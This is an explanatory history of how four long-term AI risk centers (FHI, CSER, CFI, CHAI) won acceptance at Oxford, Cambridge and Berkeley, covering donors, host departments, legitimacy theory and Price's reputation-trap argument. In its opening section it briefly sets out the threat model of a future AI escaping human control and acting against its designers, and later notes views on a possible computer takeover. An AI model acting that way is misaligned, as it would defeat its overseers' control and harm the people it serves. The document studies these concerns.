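# How long-term AI risk centers gained legitimacy inside elite universities

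## The four centers and what legitimacy means in a university

Between 2005 and 2016, academics at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley founded four research centers that study, some alongside other dangers, whether artificial intelligence (AI) could one day do lasting harm to humanity. Many of their colleagues thought the question was close to science fiction. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford came first, followed by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

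| Center | University | Year | Host department | Leading figures | First large funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford | 2005 (closed 2024) | Faculty of Philosophy | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | James Martin, through Oxford's James Martin 21st Century School |
| CSER | Cambridge | Announced 2012 | Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) | Huw Price, philosopher; Martin Rees, astronomer; Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | Jaan Tallinn (seed money) |
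| CFI | Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley | Funded 2015, opened 2016 | CRASSH | Huw Price; Zoubin Ghahramani, machine learning researcher | Leverhulme Trust (£10 million over ten years) |
| CHAI | Berkeley | 2016 | Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | Open Philanthropy ($5.6 million over five years) |

The host is clearest at Oxford, where the Faculty of Philosophy is described in the Future of Humanity Institute's closing summary as its organizational home. CRASSH is a research center and has no discipline of its own to defend. At Berkeley, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave its money to the university, and the table lists the department where Russell holds his chair. CSER and CFI are now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

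An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second part covers futures where people survive but can never recover what they lost. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of FHI by one of its longtime researchers, uses this broad definition. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, a fundraising page for CSER, defines the term more narrowly, as a threat to the existence of the species, which is probably easier to explain to a donor.

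Long-term AI risk is the danger that future AI systems more capable than people will escape human control or cause lasting catastrophe. The usual argument for taking it seriously is that designers give a system a goal that leaves out some of what they care about, and a system that is very good at pursuing that goal then has incentives to act against them. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes a similar argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the problem early. Value alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, and CHAI made it the center's main focus. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described a plan to train systems to understand what a person really wants instead of relying on their initial programming.

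### Why the subject looked speculative

Nobody could ever observe human extinction, so the evidence about its likelihood is biased as well as scarce. People who look back over humanity's past always find a record of survival, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be left to look. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark published a way to correct for this effect in 2005, and Bostrom, Sandberg and Milan Ćirković later generalized the idea under the name "anthropic shadow". There was even less evidence about AI, because no machine of the relevant kind existed.

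FHI's work on method, if anything, made these risks look harder to assess. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when a calculation gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be larger than that probability. If a safety study puts a risk at one in a billion, but one such study in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the one-in-a-billion figure is of little use, because much of the real risk may lie in the case where the study is wrong. The three applied this to the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the planet and found earlier safety analyses somewhat flawed. Their work was a respectable contribution to risk assessment, but it didn't show how to estimate the danger from a machine that nobody knew how to build. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, which describes a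 grant to CSER that began in October 2015, still attributed the difficulty of assessing such risks to a lack of serious scientific attention, though the difficulty was presumably also one reason scientists stayed away.

The subject also belonged to no discipline. Academic funders, Sandberg writes, prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these. A philosopher could treat extinction as a question in ethics, and a computer scientist could ask how to specify a goal, but neither field regarded the whole problem as its own. This changed slowly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opens by saying that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still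 called AI safety a nascent field with no independent conference, although the large AI conferences regularly hosted workshops on it.

The subject was also associated with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human body and mind, for example by greatly lengthening life or raising intelligence. FHI's early program overlapped heavily with it. On its first website, in October 2005, the institute promised to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". In 2007 it held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of reproducing a particular brain in software. Sandberg became a regular guest in the British media on extraterrestrial intelligence and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. By October 2008 FHI was offering only to bring "excellent scholarship to bear on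 big picture questions", which Sandberg calls blander wording.

The link with human enhancement was partly a liability, but it also helped FHI. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancement. FHI shared the Oxford part of the study with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was already established at the university. Enhancement could pass as applied ethics, but extinction by machine was harder to place in an academic field. Price later coined the term "reputation trap" for a subject so disreputable that anyone who examines it seriously loses standing.

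### How a research center differs from a department

A university department teaches students, appoints professors to permanent posts and draws on the university's regular budget. A research center is usually a smaller group that studies one topic, with outside funding that ends on a known date. It cannot make permanent appointments alone, and it depends on a host department for payroll, hiring panels and grant accounts. "Host department" here means the faculty, department or institute that employs the center's staff and holds its money.

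Oxford initially set up FHI for three years. By Sandberg's count, 60 percent of its funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 percent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. These figures leave out money from the European Union, so they are probably rough. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Staff worked on contracts of two or three years, and perhaps 30 percent were offered an extension. Sandberg defends the short contracts as the only way to take a chance on unusual people, because, he says, Oxford finds it basically impossible to dismiss anyone. The contracts also meant that few FHI researchers ever had a lasting claim on the university.

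CSER began with fewer resources. Its founders announced it in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Nine months later, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, Tallinn's seed money was paying for lectures, workshops and staff time to write grant applications, and the acting manager was on part-time loan from FHI. CSER could hire a full research team the following spring if the European Research Council approved a grant application then in its final round, but hiring might take longer if it didn't.

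CFI was the most secure of the four at its start because it had ten years of funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who had helped develop the proposal as CSER's executive director, welcomed the grant in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* as a big step towards lasting careers in the field. However, the jobs it created were about ten postdoctoral positions, which are normally fixed-term. At Berkeley, Russell already had roughly $2.1 million from other sources, but most of it was committed, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center of this kind without substantial new funding.

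The leaders at Cambridge and Berkeley had secure positions outside the centers. Price held a chair in philosophy, Ghahramani in information engineering and Russell in engineering. Unlike the postdocs, they would have kept their jobs if the centers had failed.

FHI's experience shows most fully what it means for a center to depend on its host. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, which pushed it towards candidates whose work other academics could recognize. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to arrange senior hires from disciplines that belonged to a faculty other than philosophy. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty of Philosophy, after the funder and the university had both approved it. Sandberg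 warns that his history is not unbiased, and the Faculty would no doubt tell this differently.

### Legitimacy, its signs and its audiences

A research center has legitimacy when the relevant people accept that it and its subject belong in a university. Most scholars of organizations start from the sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), which distinguishes three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A faculty may accept a center because its grants help with running costs and attract graduate students. Moral legitimacy rests on approval. A professor who gains nothing from a center may still support it because she thinks somebody ought to study threats to future generations. Cognitive legitimacy means that people take the organization for granted, as they do the history faculty at Cambridge, and a new center on a strange subject has little of it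 at first.

Suchman and three co-authors later revised the scheme in *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016). They added a regulatory kind, which rests on compliance with formal rules, and distinguished legitimacy from reputation, which is favorable opinion, and status, which comes from belonging to an honored group. Oxford has plenty of reputation and status, yet a center inside Oxford may have little legitimacy of its own. It may gain some from its affiliation with Oxford. Deephouse and colleagues cite an argument that people judge an unfamiliar organization partly by their feelings about the organizations affiliated with it. The research behind that argument concerned international governance schemes such as the United Nations Global Compact, however, and universities may work differently.

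They also draw on an older distinction between two kinds of attack. A performance challenge faults an organization's results but accepts its purpose, while a value challenge disputes the purpose itself. In a university, the first amounts to saying "these papers are weak" and the second to saying "this is not a subject". Publishing more papers may answer the first complaint but does much less to answer the second.

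Legitimacy is an attitude, so outsiders have to infer it from things they can see. Five signs are useful for judging it at the four centers, but all of them can mislead.

- Peer-reviewed grants show that academics outside the center judged its proposals worth paying for, which a donor's gift does not. The topic of the grant matters, however. The European Research Council gave FHI €2 million for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty, a subject much wider than AI.
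- Publication in a discipline's own journals and conferences puts the work before referees who owe the center nothing. FHI reported 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, although Sandberg concedes that staff may have written a fair number of its early publications to satisfy grants. The contrast is with work that circulates inside a sympathetic community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found AI safety researchers exchanging ideas through forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, with heavy reliance on trust and reputation.
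- Permanent posts commit a university to decades of salary, which makes them a harder sign to fake than a title or a press release.
- Colleagues' stated opinions are the most direct evidence, but people with strong views are the likeliest to speak up.
- Administrators' decisions about hiring, space, renewal and closure have real consequences for a center. They can also turn on money or paperwork and have little to do with the subject.

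These signs come from four audiences that want different things. University leaders care about the university's reputation and strategy. When Cambridge brought CSER, CFI and a third center together in the new institute in 2023, the vice-chancellor, Deborah Prentice, said in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* that the university was "rising to this challenge" of keeping technology within human capacities and needs. Praise is normal at a launch, so the decision to place the centers in the School of Arts and Humanities is better evidence of acceptance. The host department deals with a center's hiring and administration every week. In the wider discipline, philosophers or AI researchers at other universities mostly have no direct contact with the center and judge it by its papers and their authors' names.

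Funders can back a subject before any of the others accept it, and some do so in the hope of changing their minds. Open Philanthropy wrote that a well-funded center at a major university might "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. It gave a 50 percent chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers would consider CHAI's reputation in the field reasonably good.

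A center can please one audience while losing the support of another. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million, and the donation behind the grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to Sandberg, much of the money went unspent because the Faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later stopped it altogether.

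## How a donor and a new school brought the subject into Oxford

FHI's first grant was a fraction of that size and did not come from the Faculty of Philosophy, but Nick Bostrom was already working there. He held a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship in the Faculty from 2003 to 2005, according to Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, and was publishing in philosophy journals on subjects that most philosophers did not work on. His paper "Astronomical Waste", published in *Utilitas* in 2003, argues that the future could contain so much happiness that any delay in reaching it is a serious loss. A postdoctoral fellow has no budget and usually no permanent post, so Bostrom could not have set up an institute on his own.

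### Martin's gift and Bostrom's pitch

The money came from James Martin, a British-born computing consultant who had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and made a fortune from books, lectures and consulting. Garner (2005), in *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School*, traced the plan for a new school to a meeting between Martin and John Hood about three years earlier in Bermuda, where Martin had a home. Hood had not yet taken up his post as Oxford's vice-chancellor, and he acted on the idea as soon as he arrived. Chris Patten, the university's chancellor, recalls in the School's ten-year report, *Ideas into Action*, Martin explaining his aims in Patten's London drawing room. Because Martin was dealing directly with the university's leaders, his plan did not have to start in a faculty committee.

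Newspapers at the time put the gift at £60 million. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* described an endowment that would yield about £3 million a year for research indefinitely. Later accounts put the gift above £70 million and call it the largest Oxford had received. The Independent later reported that Martin had visited several universities and chose Oxford because he thought it offered the best opportunity for world-class research. He also told Garner that he wanted human solutions, and that an American university would have drifted towards technological ones.

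*The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), by the journalist Tom Ough, gives the fullest account of how some of this money reached Bostrom. Julian Savulescu, an Oxford philosopher who shared Bostrom's interest in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin meant to fund research on the future. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which handles donors. Ough interviewed Bostrom, so the account of these two steps is fairly reliable.

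The better-known story, which is institute lore, is that Oxford seated Bostrom beside Martin at a dinner for large donors, Bostrom talked about existential risk and transhumanism, and Martin came away deeply impressed. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and he says there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013, and Ough could not find his version of the story. There may well have been such a dinner, but it probably explains less than the story suggests, because the two men had already come across each other. Martin also put Bostrom in a documentary he produced in 2006.

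Martin was probably easy to persuade. When he announced the gift, he spoke of problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself", which is close to a definition of existential risk. The newspapers listed more conventional topics for the School: climate change, ageing populations, inequality and epidemics, but not AI.

FHI took only a small part of the money, so Oxford could afford to fund it even if it failed. The initial grant was enough for a few people for three years. Sandberg puts that grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £190,000 a year. That was about 6 percent of the income Oxford expected from the endowment.

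### Allies inside Oxford

The James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, had a small staff that funded research teams whose members stayed in Oxford's existing departments. A press officer told Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, that "it's a virtual school in a way," because it had no real central base. Martin thought that university researchers had become too specialized, and this arrangement let him pay for work that crossed faculties without persuading each faculty to change what it did. FHI therefore answered to both the School, which paid for it, and the Faculty of Philosophy, which employed its staff. Bostrom (2009) listed both as his affiliation in *The Future of Humanity*.

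The School's criteria suited a subject that nobody else would fund. *Ideas into Action* lists them as they stood in 2015: research had to be of the highest academic quality, deal with a problem of global scale, have a real effect outside academia, and be impossible without the School's support. Under the last criterion, being turned down by every other funder helped an applicant, though it might make an ordinary grantmaker hesitate. The rules may have been looser in 2005, when the School did not yet have a director. But Ian Goldin, who became its founding director in 2006, describes the same approach in the report, calling the School a "kickstarter" for experimental research and complaining that funding councils have struggled to support work that crosses disciplines.

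In return, Goldin wanted more than excellent research. Sandberg recalls that each of the School's institutes also had to answer the "so what?" question of how its research could change the world. FHI learned to do this early. In July 2008 it helped to run a day-long workshop at the School on government and catastrophic risk, under the retired diplomat Crispin Tickell. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) sets out the discussion and gives recommendations to government. The workshop probably did little for FHI's standing among philosophers, but it gave the School a reason to keep funding FHI.

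Martin kept visiting Oxford and argued for FHI when he did. He also took a special interest in its research and attended its 2008 conference. After Martin's death, Goldin told The Independent that he had been "intimately involved" with the School and its programs. Martin was also a donor who might give again, and in 2009 he offered $50 million if others would match it. Thirty donors did so within a year, according to *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (Newman, 2010), and the money was to pay for 19 new projects at the School. *James Martin's death*, a tribute on the online forum LessWrong, says that "Without him, there would have been no FHI." This is probably right, even allowing for the generosity of tributes, because Sandberg names no other source of initial funding.

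Savulescu did more for FHI than pass on a tip. He had held Oxford's Uehiro Chair in Practical Ethics since 2002 and had founded the Uehiro Centre a year later, according to Munk Debates' *Julian Savulescu*, a speaker's biography. Open to Debate's *Julian Savulescu* adds that he directed a program on ethics and the biosciences in the Martin School. He therefore had a chair, which Bostrom lacked, and ties to both the School and the philosophers. FHI developed inside and alongside his center. The two shared offices in Littlegate House, among many small research groups, and Heather Bradshaw-Martin of the Uehiro Centre helped set up the institute.

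The Uehiro Centre's broad view of practical ethics may have mattered more than its rooms. Sandberg describes a shared understanding that practical ethics could cover global policy and help for future generations as well as bedside medicine. On that reading, human extinction was an odd topic within an accepted field, so FHI did not have to argue for a new field.

Derek Parfit's role is less clear. He was one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time, and his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) ends by arguing that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent. In FHI's early days, Bostrom and Sandberg lodged in his house, where Bostrom had the master bedroom and collected the other lodgers' rent. Ough reports secondhand that Parfit received *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on AI, as a "work of importance", but the book came out nine years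 after FHI was founded.

A champion is a senior academic who uses their standing to support a new center. Neither Ough nor Sandberg describes Parfit doing this for FHI with administrators or the Faculty. His regard presumably helped persuade other philosophers that his lodgers were serious people. Savulescu comes closer to being a champion, since he gave the institute space, shared a large grant with it and edited a book on human enhancement with its director.

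### Work that other academics could recognize

Bostrom began circulating *The Future of Humanity* in 2007, and he opens its abstract by admitting that people often see the subject as "a topic for idle speculation". Much of FHI's early work seems designed to change that view.

ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of human enhancement, examined the ethics of biotechnologies that might make people think better, feel happier, do better at sport or live longer. Oxford's share was cognitive enhancement. *EU ENHANCE project* (2006), a blog post from the time, places the study in the European Commission's Sixth Framework Programme, which paid for research across Europe. According to Sandberg, the staff produced the "deliverables" the grant required and used the project as a protected space for the questions that really interested them.

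The work was still real philosophy. In July 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord published a paper that introduced the "reversal test". Suppose somebody thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence. The test is to ask them whether it would be good to lower it. Hardly anybody says yes. But a person who objects to a change in either direction is implying that the present level is about the best one, and needs to give a reason. Without one, the objection may rest on nothing more than status quo bias. A philosopher with no interest in extinction or thinking machines could use or attack this argument. By 2011 FHI's most cited article was another paper on enhancement, Bostrom and Sandberg's survey of its methods, ethics and regulation.

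Appointments followed a similar pattern. When members of the Faculty interviewed Sandberg in July 2005, he explained some neuroscience, the field of his doctorate, and mentioned that he could design websites. In 2006 FHI hired Rebecca Roache to work on the ethics of enhancement, Rafaela Hillerbrand on decisions under risk and Nicholas Shackel on theoretical ethics. None of the three came to work on AI, and outsiders on an appointment panel could judge candidates like these by familiar standards.

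FHI's first achievements report lists 40 journal papers, nearly two a month, which is a startling number for so small a group. It also lists 43 other articles and book chapters and five books. Hillerbrand and Shackel had arrived only in December 2006, so the total presumably includes work by associates or work started elsewhere. One of the papers, a short piece by Tegmark and Bostrom on doomsday catastrophes, appeared in *Nature* in December 2005, when the institute was about six months old.

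Referees had accepted the work, but that doesn't show how many people noticed it. Rice's timeline gives yearly counts of Google Scholar results that mention the institute by name. It lists 16 in 2006, 53 in 2008 and 50 in 2010, some of which must be FHI's own papers, and 113 in 2014.

FHI made catastrophe itself a central topic in July 2008, when it held an international conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. This class is wider than existential risks because it includes disasters from which humanity would recover. The organizers asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100 and, according to the institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* website, published the main results as its first research report. The survey was informal and covered only people who had chosen to attend such a conference, so it is weak evidence about the risks, but it was more useful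 for turning a vague worry into something academics could dispute.

In September Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The essays covered threats including asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. Asteroids and nuclear war already had recognized experts, so their inclusion lent credibility to a more speculative subject. The conference treated AI as one topic among several. Its speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on the dangers of AI who had worked outside universities. A conference on AI risk alone, with Yudkowsky as a main attraction, would have been much easier to dismiss. Sandberg regards the event as a milestone in building an academic community around these risks. That seems fair, although FHI had largely invited that community itself.

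### Who paid, and what the money cost

The Martin School supplied about three-fifths of FHI's income up to 2016, and Sandberg's sums for each source show how the money came in.

| Source | Years | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | The institute's general work |
| Martin School, technology program | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
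| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million | Donations |

These rows total about £4.2 million, less than a third of what Open Philanthropy granted in 2018 alone. Another private donor added £225,000 to the technology program, but Sandberg does not make clear whether the last row includes it. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of direct funding. The later £1.2 million came through a separate program, which is probably why the School does not count it.

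The table omits public research grants, including the one FHI won from the European Research Council in 2015. Even so, for most of its first decade the institute relied on funding from one benefactor's school, a company and a few individuals. The Martin School considered academic quality, but FHI's survival never depended on the specialist committees that decide what most philosophers get to work on.

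FHI still had to compete for some academic grants, which took up time. According to an online comment that Sandberg reproduces in a footnote, the institute lacked unrestricted funds, so it had to "chase academic funding pots" and then do the less relevant work that came with them. The resulting papers reassured academics, but the commenter warned that private donors might look at that work, decide that FHI had lost its focus and withhold their money, which would force it to chase still more grants.

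The Amlin money raised a similar difficulty. Insurers rely on the same few catastrophe models, so if one is wrong, many firms will misjudge the same risk at once and could fail together. FHI studied how this might happen and in 2015 helped produce a system for scoring the risk. Sandberg thinks the work was useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. As far as he knows, the work with Amlin was also the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford philosophy.

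It is hard to judge how much of this effort was wasted. The School did extend its first grant, which would presumably have been harder to justify with few publications.

### The late turn to AI

FHI's staff had worried about AI from the start. Bostrom was writing about machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's future as early as 2001, and Sandberg says it was one of the risks that most concerned the institute. But for several years AI was not a core part of FHI's academic research. When Bostrom introduced FHI at its welcome event, he described three streams of work: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying very large questions.

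The change began in 2009, when Bostrom started writing a book about existential risk in general. The chapter on AI grew far beyond its planned length and eventually became *Superintelligence*. By 2010 the enhancement work was winding down. The staff had concluded that the debate, though still popular, would probably matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risk or AI. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI. Participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new company, gave a talk. Stuart Armstrong joined as a technical AI safety researcher that year, and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

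Bostrom's reasoning about superintelligent systems seems to have come first, and better results in AI then made the subject easier to pursue. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough links the shift to the revival of AI research in the early 2010s, but the dates fit only partly. Bostrom's chapter was growing and the conference had taken place before 2012, when image recognition results convinced many researchers that neural networks worked.

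Funding also affected what FHI studied. While ENHANCE was running, FHI had to produce research on enhancement for the European Commission. In 2011 it secured the second Martin School grant, worth about £400,000 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. The grant's stated mission was to study "long-range technological change" and the social effects of future technologies, which clearly covered AI.

FHI's founding is therefore limited evidence of Oxford's view of AI. In 2005 the university accepted a small group under a very broad name that planned to work mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, so nobody had to decide whether a machine might end humanity. By the time that question became FHI's main subject, the institute had five years of papers, a book from the university's own press and a place on the Faculty's payroll. If Bostrom had asked in 2005 for an institute devoted to AI risk, Oxford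 might well have refused, though with Martin as the donor it is hard to be sure.

### The limits of a donor's support

Martin's gift made FHI possible, largely bypassing the philosophers. The vice-chancellor wanted the School, the development office heard Bostrom's pitch, and the School funded FHI. FHI needed the Faculty to employ its people but not to agree that the subject was good philosophy, so it could go for years without winning or even having that argument.

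Bostrom's way of protecting his staff made this worse. FHI researchers did not have to teach, and he tried to shield them from other routine academic duties. This was probably good for the research. But faculty colleagues get to know each other largely through teaching, examining and committees, and FHI's staff did less of this than most. Ough writes that, by all accounts, Bostrom himself spent little time on relations with the Faculty. Sandberg lists the failure to invest in university politics among the institute's main mistakes, and adds that FHI several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take what it told them.

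An academic in another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". One anonymous remark is weak evidence, and most people who have publicly described the relationship worked for FHI. Faculty members had also agreed to hire Sandberg, and in 2011 the Faculty collaborated with the Martin School on the technology program, so in these early years the Faculty was probably more tolerant of FHI than hostile to it.

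When Martin died in June 2013, FHI hung his picture in its main seminar room. Some later funders gave FHI far more money than he did. But Martin had paid for a whole school at Oxford and spoke up for FHI whenever he visited, and none of them could do the same.

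## How Martin Rees and Huw Price lent their standing at Cambridge

At Oxford, a donor had provided the money first, largely bypassing the philosophers. At Cambridge, Martin Rees and Huw Price, two of the university's best-known professors, decided that it should have a center for existential risk and publicly put their names to CSER. They then spent nearly three years finding enough money to hire a research team.

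### A taxi in Copenhagen and a dinner at Trinity

In September 2011 Huw Price was moving from Sydney to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. At a conference in Copenhagen on the way, he shared a taxi with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to found the internet phone service Skype. Price (2013) recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he asked Tallinn what he was working on. Tallinn said that, among other things, he was trying to improve humanity's odds against dangerous AI. He thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. Price already knew the argument, but he had never met anyone from the software business who found it so pressing.

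Price also knew Martin Rees a little, through people who worked on the philosophy of cosmology, and knew that Rees had written about technological catastrophe. After arriving in October, he began trying to bring Rees and Tallinn together. In the University of Cambridge's *Tim Crane and Huw Price Interview Transcription*, an early 2012 conversation with a fellow philosopher, he calls himself "a kind of catalyst". He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, where colleagues queued to shake his hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren.

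On 1 February 2012 Tallinn gave a public lecture for Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, which connects academics with government. According to the center's summary, he suggested that a machine with general intelligence would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in a program, and that perhaps 300 people in the world could create one. Price says the lecture was very well received. But claims like these needed support from people with a scientific reputation to lose.

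That spring, in one of the planning talks, Price remarked to Rees that some of the issues looked "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going unexamined simply because of their reputation. Price recounted this ten years later in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), but his memory is probably sound, because he used the same word to a reporter in November 2012. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) quotes him saying that people tended to regard the danger from AI as "a flakey concern" and that the founders wanted to push it forward in the "respectable scientific community".

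### What each founder brought

Rees had the most standing to lend. He was Astronomer Royal, an honorary title for a leading British astronomer, and sat in the House of Lords. He had spent five years as president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and was still Master of Trinity when the planning began. He had also written about the subject in *Our Final Century* (2003), where he put the chance that civilization would end by 2100 as high as 50:50. Whitehead repeated that estimate in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*. Rees became president of the Royal Society two years after the book was published, so his pessimism about technology had evidently not ruined his reputation.

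He supported research on AI risk without claiming to know how serious the risk was, and he never staked his reputation on AI in particular. In an interview published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, apparently from about 2017, he names cyberattacks and the misuse of biotechnology as the threats that worry him most in the short term. He says a computer takeover is possible but leans towards thinking it "rather remote in the future".

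Price brought a famous chair and a more moderate argument than Tallinn's. He researched time, causation and the philosophy of physics, and said he was no expert on AI. In his 2013 essay, he argues that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, which is limited by biological constraints such as the size of the birth canal and the energy a brain can use. Technology doesn't have the same limits, so he thinks machines will probably match or exceed human intelligence at some point. He sees no good grounds for confidence that humans would come through that change reasonably well. He had told Crane that he was "not at all convinced" by Tallinn's picture of a sudden catastrophe. A colleague who found Tallinn's odds absurd could accept Price's version, since that meant agreeing only that somebody should look into the matter early.

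Tallinn supplied the first money and his reputation as a practical engineer. Price was struck that someone with his feet "so firmly on the ground" in the industry was worried, and he repeated the point in interviews and in print. He obviously expected it to persuade others as it had persuaded him. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because building a phone service doesn't give anyone special knowledge of machine intelligence. But it did counter the suspicion that only philosophers and science fiction writers believed in the danger.

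Rees and Price both championed the center by attaching their names to it and using their contacts to help it. Savulescu had helped FHI from a chair at Oxford, but nobody there had held both a senior post and a national scientific office like the one Rees had held.

### The reputation trap and the counterweight

The founders were open about wanting to use Cambridge's name. In a June 2012 statement, reproduced in the Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), they hoped to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's intellectual resources, "and of the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence", towards the problem. Price developed the reasoning further in a 2015 essay for the online magazine *Aeon* and in his 2022 paper.

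Price starts from the reputation trap, in which most scientists avoid a disreputable subject to protect their standing, and those who work on it have so little standing left that others ignore their evidence, however good it is. The trap maintains itself because respectable scientists don't repeat the experiments, and everyone treats the lack of respectable experiments as a reason not to bother. Price accepts that this is often useful, since scientists have to ignore most fringe claims to get any work done, and the good ones tend to be accepted eventually. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, for example, were scorned for years for their idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and then won a Nobel Prize for it.

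His next premise is about which mistakes are worse. A false positive here means investigating a danger that turns out to be imaginary, and a false negative means dismissing a real one. Price draws on the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms and courts handle error in opposite ways. Doctors admit many people with harmless chest pain so as not to send home someone having a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. Price thinks science should treat catastrophic risks as the emergency room treats chest pain, because a warning is no use if scientists accept it only after the catastrophe.

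Ignoring a real danger can cost far more than studying one that turns out not to exist. As an invented example, suppose a study costs £1 million. If the danger is real, ignoring it will do £1 billion of harm, and an early study would prevent a tenth of that, or £100 million. On average, the study is then worth its cost if there is at least a 1 in 100 chance that the danger is real. Price suggests 1 in 20 as a generous threshold for paying attention. At those odds, 20 such studies would cost £20 million, and although 19 would probably find nothing, the other would save £100 million. By contrast, if the only harm from ignoring an ordinary scientific idea is a delay that costs £2 million, the same study needs an even chance of success.

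Price concludes from these premises that a respected institution should act as a "reputational counterweight". The trap discourages serious attention to a subject, and the institution uses its good name to encourage it until somebody has checked whether the subject deserves it. Cambridge was better suited to this than a new institute with no reputation. The argument also assumes, though Price doesn't dwell on it, that the association will raise the subject's reputation rather than lower the institution's. Rees could presumably take that risk more easily than a junior lecturer.

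The example also shows a weakness in the argument. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the £1 million study saves only £100,000 on average and isn't worth doing. But nobody can reliably tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 for an event that has never happened. And if the harm is human extinction, which most people would value at far more than £1 billion, almost any warning passes the test, and no university can investigate every one. Price himself raises this danger of "opening the floodgates" and says he isn't sure how to avoid it. In the Templeton interview he put the existential risk from AI this century between "naught" and 10 percent, "at a rough guess", and gave the same range for synthetic biology. That range is consistent with almost any view of how much attention AI deserves.

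### Cold fusion as a test of the theory

While Price was helping to plan CSER, he was also following cold fusion, his own test case, though an awkward one for his cause. Cold fusion is the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse and release useful heat at around room temperature. Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in 1989 that they had seen this in palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce the result, and most physicists dismissed the subject. Price argued in 2015 that it was caught in a reputation trap, even though it might provide a new source of clean energy and would cost little to investigate. He expected the field to become mainstream soon.

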